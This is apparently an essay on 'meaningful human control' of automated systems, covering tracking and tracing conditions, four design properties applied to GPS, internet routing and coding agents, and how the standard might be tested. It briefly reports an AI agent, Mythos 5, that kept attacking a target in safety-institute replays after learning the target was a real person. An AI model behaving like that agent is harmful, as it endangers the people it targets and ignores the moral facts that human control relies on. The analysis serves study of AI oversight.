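Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to delete a folder, believing that it contains duplicates, when it contains the only copies of the company's contracts. The manager's belief, together with the wish to save space, is what philosophers call a motivating reason, because it explains the order. The fact that no other copies exist is a normative reason against deleting the folder, whether or not the manager knows about it. An agent that tracked the manager's motivating reasons would delete the contracts.

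Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between these two kinds of reason, and that most attempts to apply it have used the wrong one, by having systems follow people's intentions and plans. Drug addicts act on strong motives. If they lack control, it is because they can't respond to the good reasons they have to stop. A theory that bases its idea of control on cases like this should require machines to respond to normative reasons too.

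That makes it harder to say whose reasons a system is tracking. Some supporters of the theory use tracking to find out who is responsible. If a car follows the driver's reasons, they say, the driver is responsible for what it does. But many moral theories hold that at least some reasons are the same for everybody. If preventing a death is a reason for the driver to brake, it is equally a reason for the car's designer and for the regulator. A car that brakes for this reason is tracking the reasons of all three, so tracking can't show which of them is responsible.

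Supporters could deny that people share reasons in this way, or go back to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to separate the two conditions, so that tracking tests only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

This remedy works well for the telephone exchange. Everyone has a reason to want emergency calls to get through, but only the engineer and the company made the rule. But the remedy doesn't settle which reasons are the right ones. A carrier's router that sends traffic over a longer route through a paying customer's network is following the carrier's commercial reasons. A user whose video call suffers might say that the router should respond to other reasons, and tracing can't resolve that disagreement.

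### Four properties for engineers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. Its examples are a self-driving car whose driver must stay alert and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The system should have a defined domain of use. Carmakers already specify on which roads and in what weather a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits, because a system can do things it ought not to do.

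People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. A car is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is steering while its software treats the driver as in charge.

Responsibility should match a person's authority, and authority should match ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

If a reviewer has the authority to refuse any action but only seconds to judge it, it would be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible for every action that goes ahead.

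Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions to people. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. This is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires records that others can inspect.

The table assesses GPS, internet routing and a coding agent against these properties. The assessments are debatable, especially the one for the agent, which depends heavily on how people set the agent up.

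| Property | GPS | Internet routing | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain of use | Mostly. A public standard states how accurate the signals should be, though nobody limits what people use them for. | Partly. A standard defines how routers compare routes, but nobody decides which services may depend on them. | Partly. Permissions can confine the agent to one project, but "fix the bug" leaves its task open. |
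| Compatible understanding | Partly. Staff know the system well, but in 2016 their monitoring missed bad data for over eight hours. | Only within each network. Nobody sees the whole, and specialists can't fully explain how it behaves. | Often poor. The user may see only a one-line command, and the agent may misjudge what the user has agreed to. |
| Responsibility matched to authority and ability | Yes. One crew can halt uploads or withdraw a satellite, and the Space Force answers for the service. | Not across networks. Cloudflare couldn't make other networks reject a false route to its own service. | On paper. The user can refuse any command, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous one. |
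| Links from actions to people | Yes. The Air Force traced the 2016 fault to its ground software. | Partly. An announcement lists the networks it passed through, but not who set their policies. | Partly. Logs can connect each action to a user's request, but no person chose the action itself. |

Internet routing does worst on responsibility. In the Eletronet incident, each network that accepted the false route had followed its own policy. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm and it becomes hard to say who should answer for it. The internet still works well most of the time, so a system can be reliable without being under meaningful human control as a whole.

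A coding agent can do better, largely satisfying all four properties, if a developer confines it to a copy of one project, reads its plan, and tests and reviews its changes before releasing them. It would do badly on most of these properties if it ran unattended on a company's live database.

### Whether the standard can be tested

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too vague to enforce. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military decision-making, wrote in 2019 that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the context in which people have to apply them. Calvert adds that researchers have since interpreted the term in so many ways that their interpretations seem to be diverging. The UN talks support the critics' view, since Russia and Austria can both endorse human control while wanting nearly opposite rules.

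A standard for human control can start out vague and still work, because the law often begins with a broad standard, such as reasonable care, and fills in the details for each trade. Several researchers are trying to do this for human control. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose if-then rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part states what people must do, such as confine the weapon to set limits, supervise it throughout, or make all the critical decisions themselves. A company could write similar rules for AI agents. For example, if an agent works on a copy of the data, it may act freely within that copy, but if it works on live data, a person must approve every deletion.

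For automated driving, Calvert and other researchers have developed a score for the tracing condition. They identify the parts of the system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and rate how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any autonomous system and includes people who don't operate it, such as designers and regulators. This suits infrastructure better than a test of the operator alone, because people make most decisions about a network when designing it. A high score would still need checking against how often those people prevent harm.

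The tracking condition suggests testing a system more directly by changing a morally important fact and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute came close to this in its replays of Mythos 5's attack. Telling the agent that its target was a real person gave it a moral reason to stop, but it didn't stop, whereas an explicit ban usually stopped it.

A tester can also run such an experiment on a router, by changing an owner's preference and checking which route the router selects. The result is more informative for a router than for an agent, because the router will do the same thing next time. Testers need many runs and many different facts to test an agent.

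### Responsibility without power

Green criticizes oversight rules for shifting blame to whoever approved a system's output, and demands for human control of AI agents can have the same effect. A company could appoint a "responsible person" for a thousand agents and treat the problem as solved.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject this use of the idea, writing that people should not serve as ethical or legal scapegoats. By their inequality, someone who can't control a system can't carry the responsibility for it, so a company that appoints such a person fails to meet the standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about pilots. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft will allow a safe response in an emergency, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that. If one of them fails, responsibility moves to that person. Santoni de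 Sio and van den Hoven add that blame without real control is both unfair and hard to enforce in court.

The FCC reasoned similarly when it attributed AT&T's 2024 outage to the company rather than to the employee who loaded the faulty configuration.

This reply is convincing as a reading of the standard, but the standard could still be misused. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability becomes clear if people can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. That would protect a careful engineer with good records, but it could be harsh on a reviewer whose employer keeps the logs, or who never had time to check decisions before approving them. Whether the standard is fair depends largely on whether the company must also prove that it gave its staff the time, information and authority they needed.

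### When more human control makes things worse

People sometimes make worse decisions than the machines they supervise. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. During the San Francisco power cut, some of Waymo's taxis sat in jammed streets waiting for staff to answer. Russia similarly argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

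On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, such cases count against human intervention at the moment of action, which is different from human control. Modern airliners have a system that steers them away from each other when a collision is seconds away. Pilots follow it by default but can override it. Everyone on board wants the planes to miss each other, and in those seconds the system acts on that reason better than a pilot could. An airline that made the system wait for the pilot's approval would weaken human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it.

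The reply doesn't help those who, like Asaro, define control as a person's decision shortly before each attack. They have to accept that requiring that decision may sometimes lead to worse results, or show that it won't. The Red Cross takes the second approach, arguing that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. That is partly a prediction about technology, and better machines could prove it wrong.

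The Holy See holds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. This is a coherent reason to require a human decision even if some lives are lost as a result. The argument is much weaker for telephone calls or software repairs, where hardly anyone thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide.
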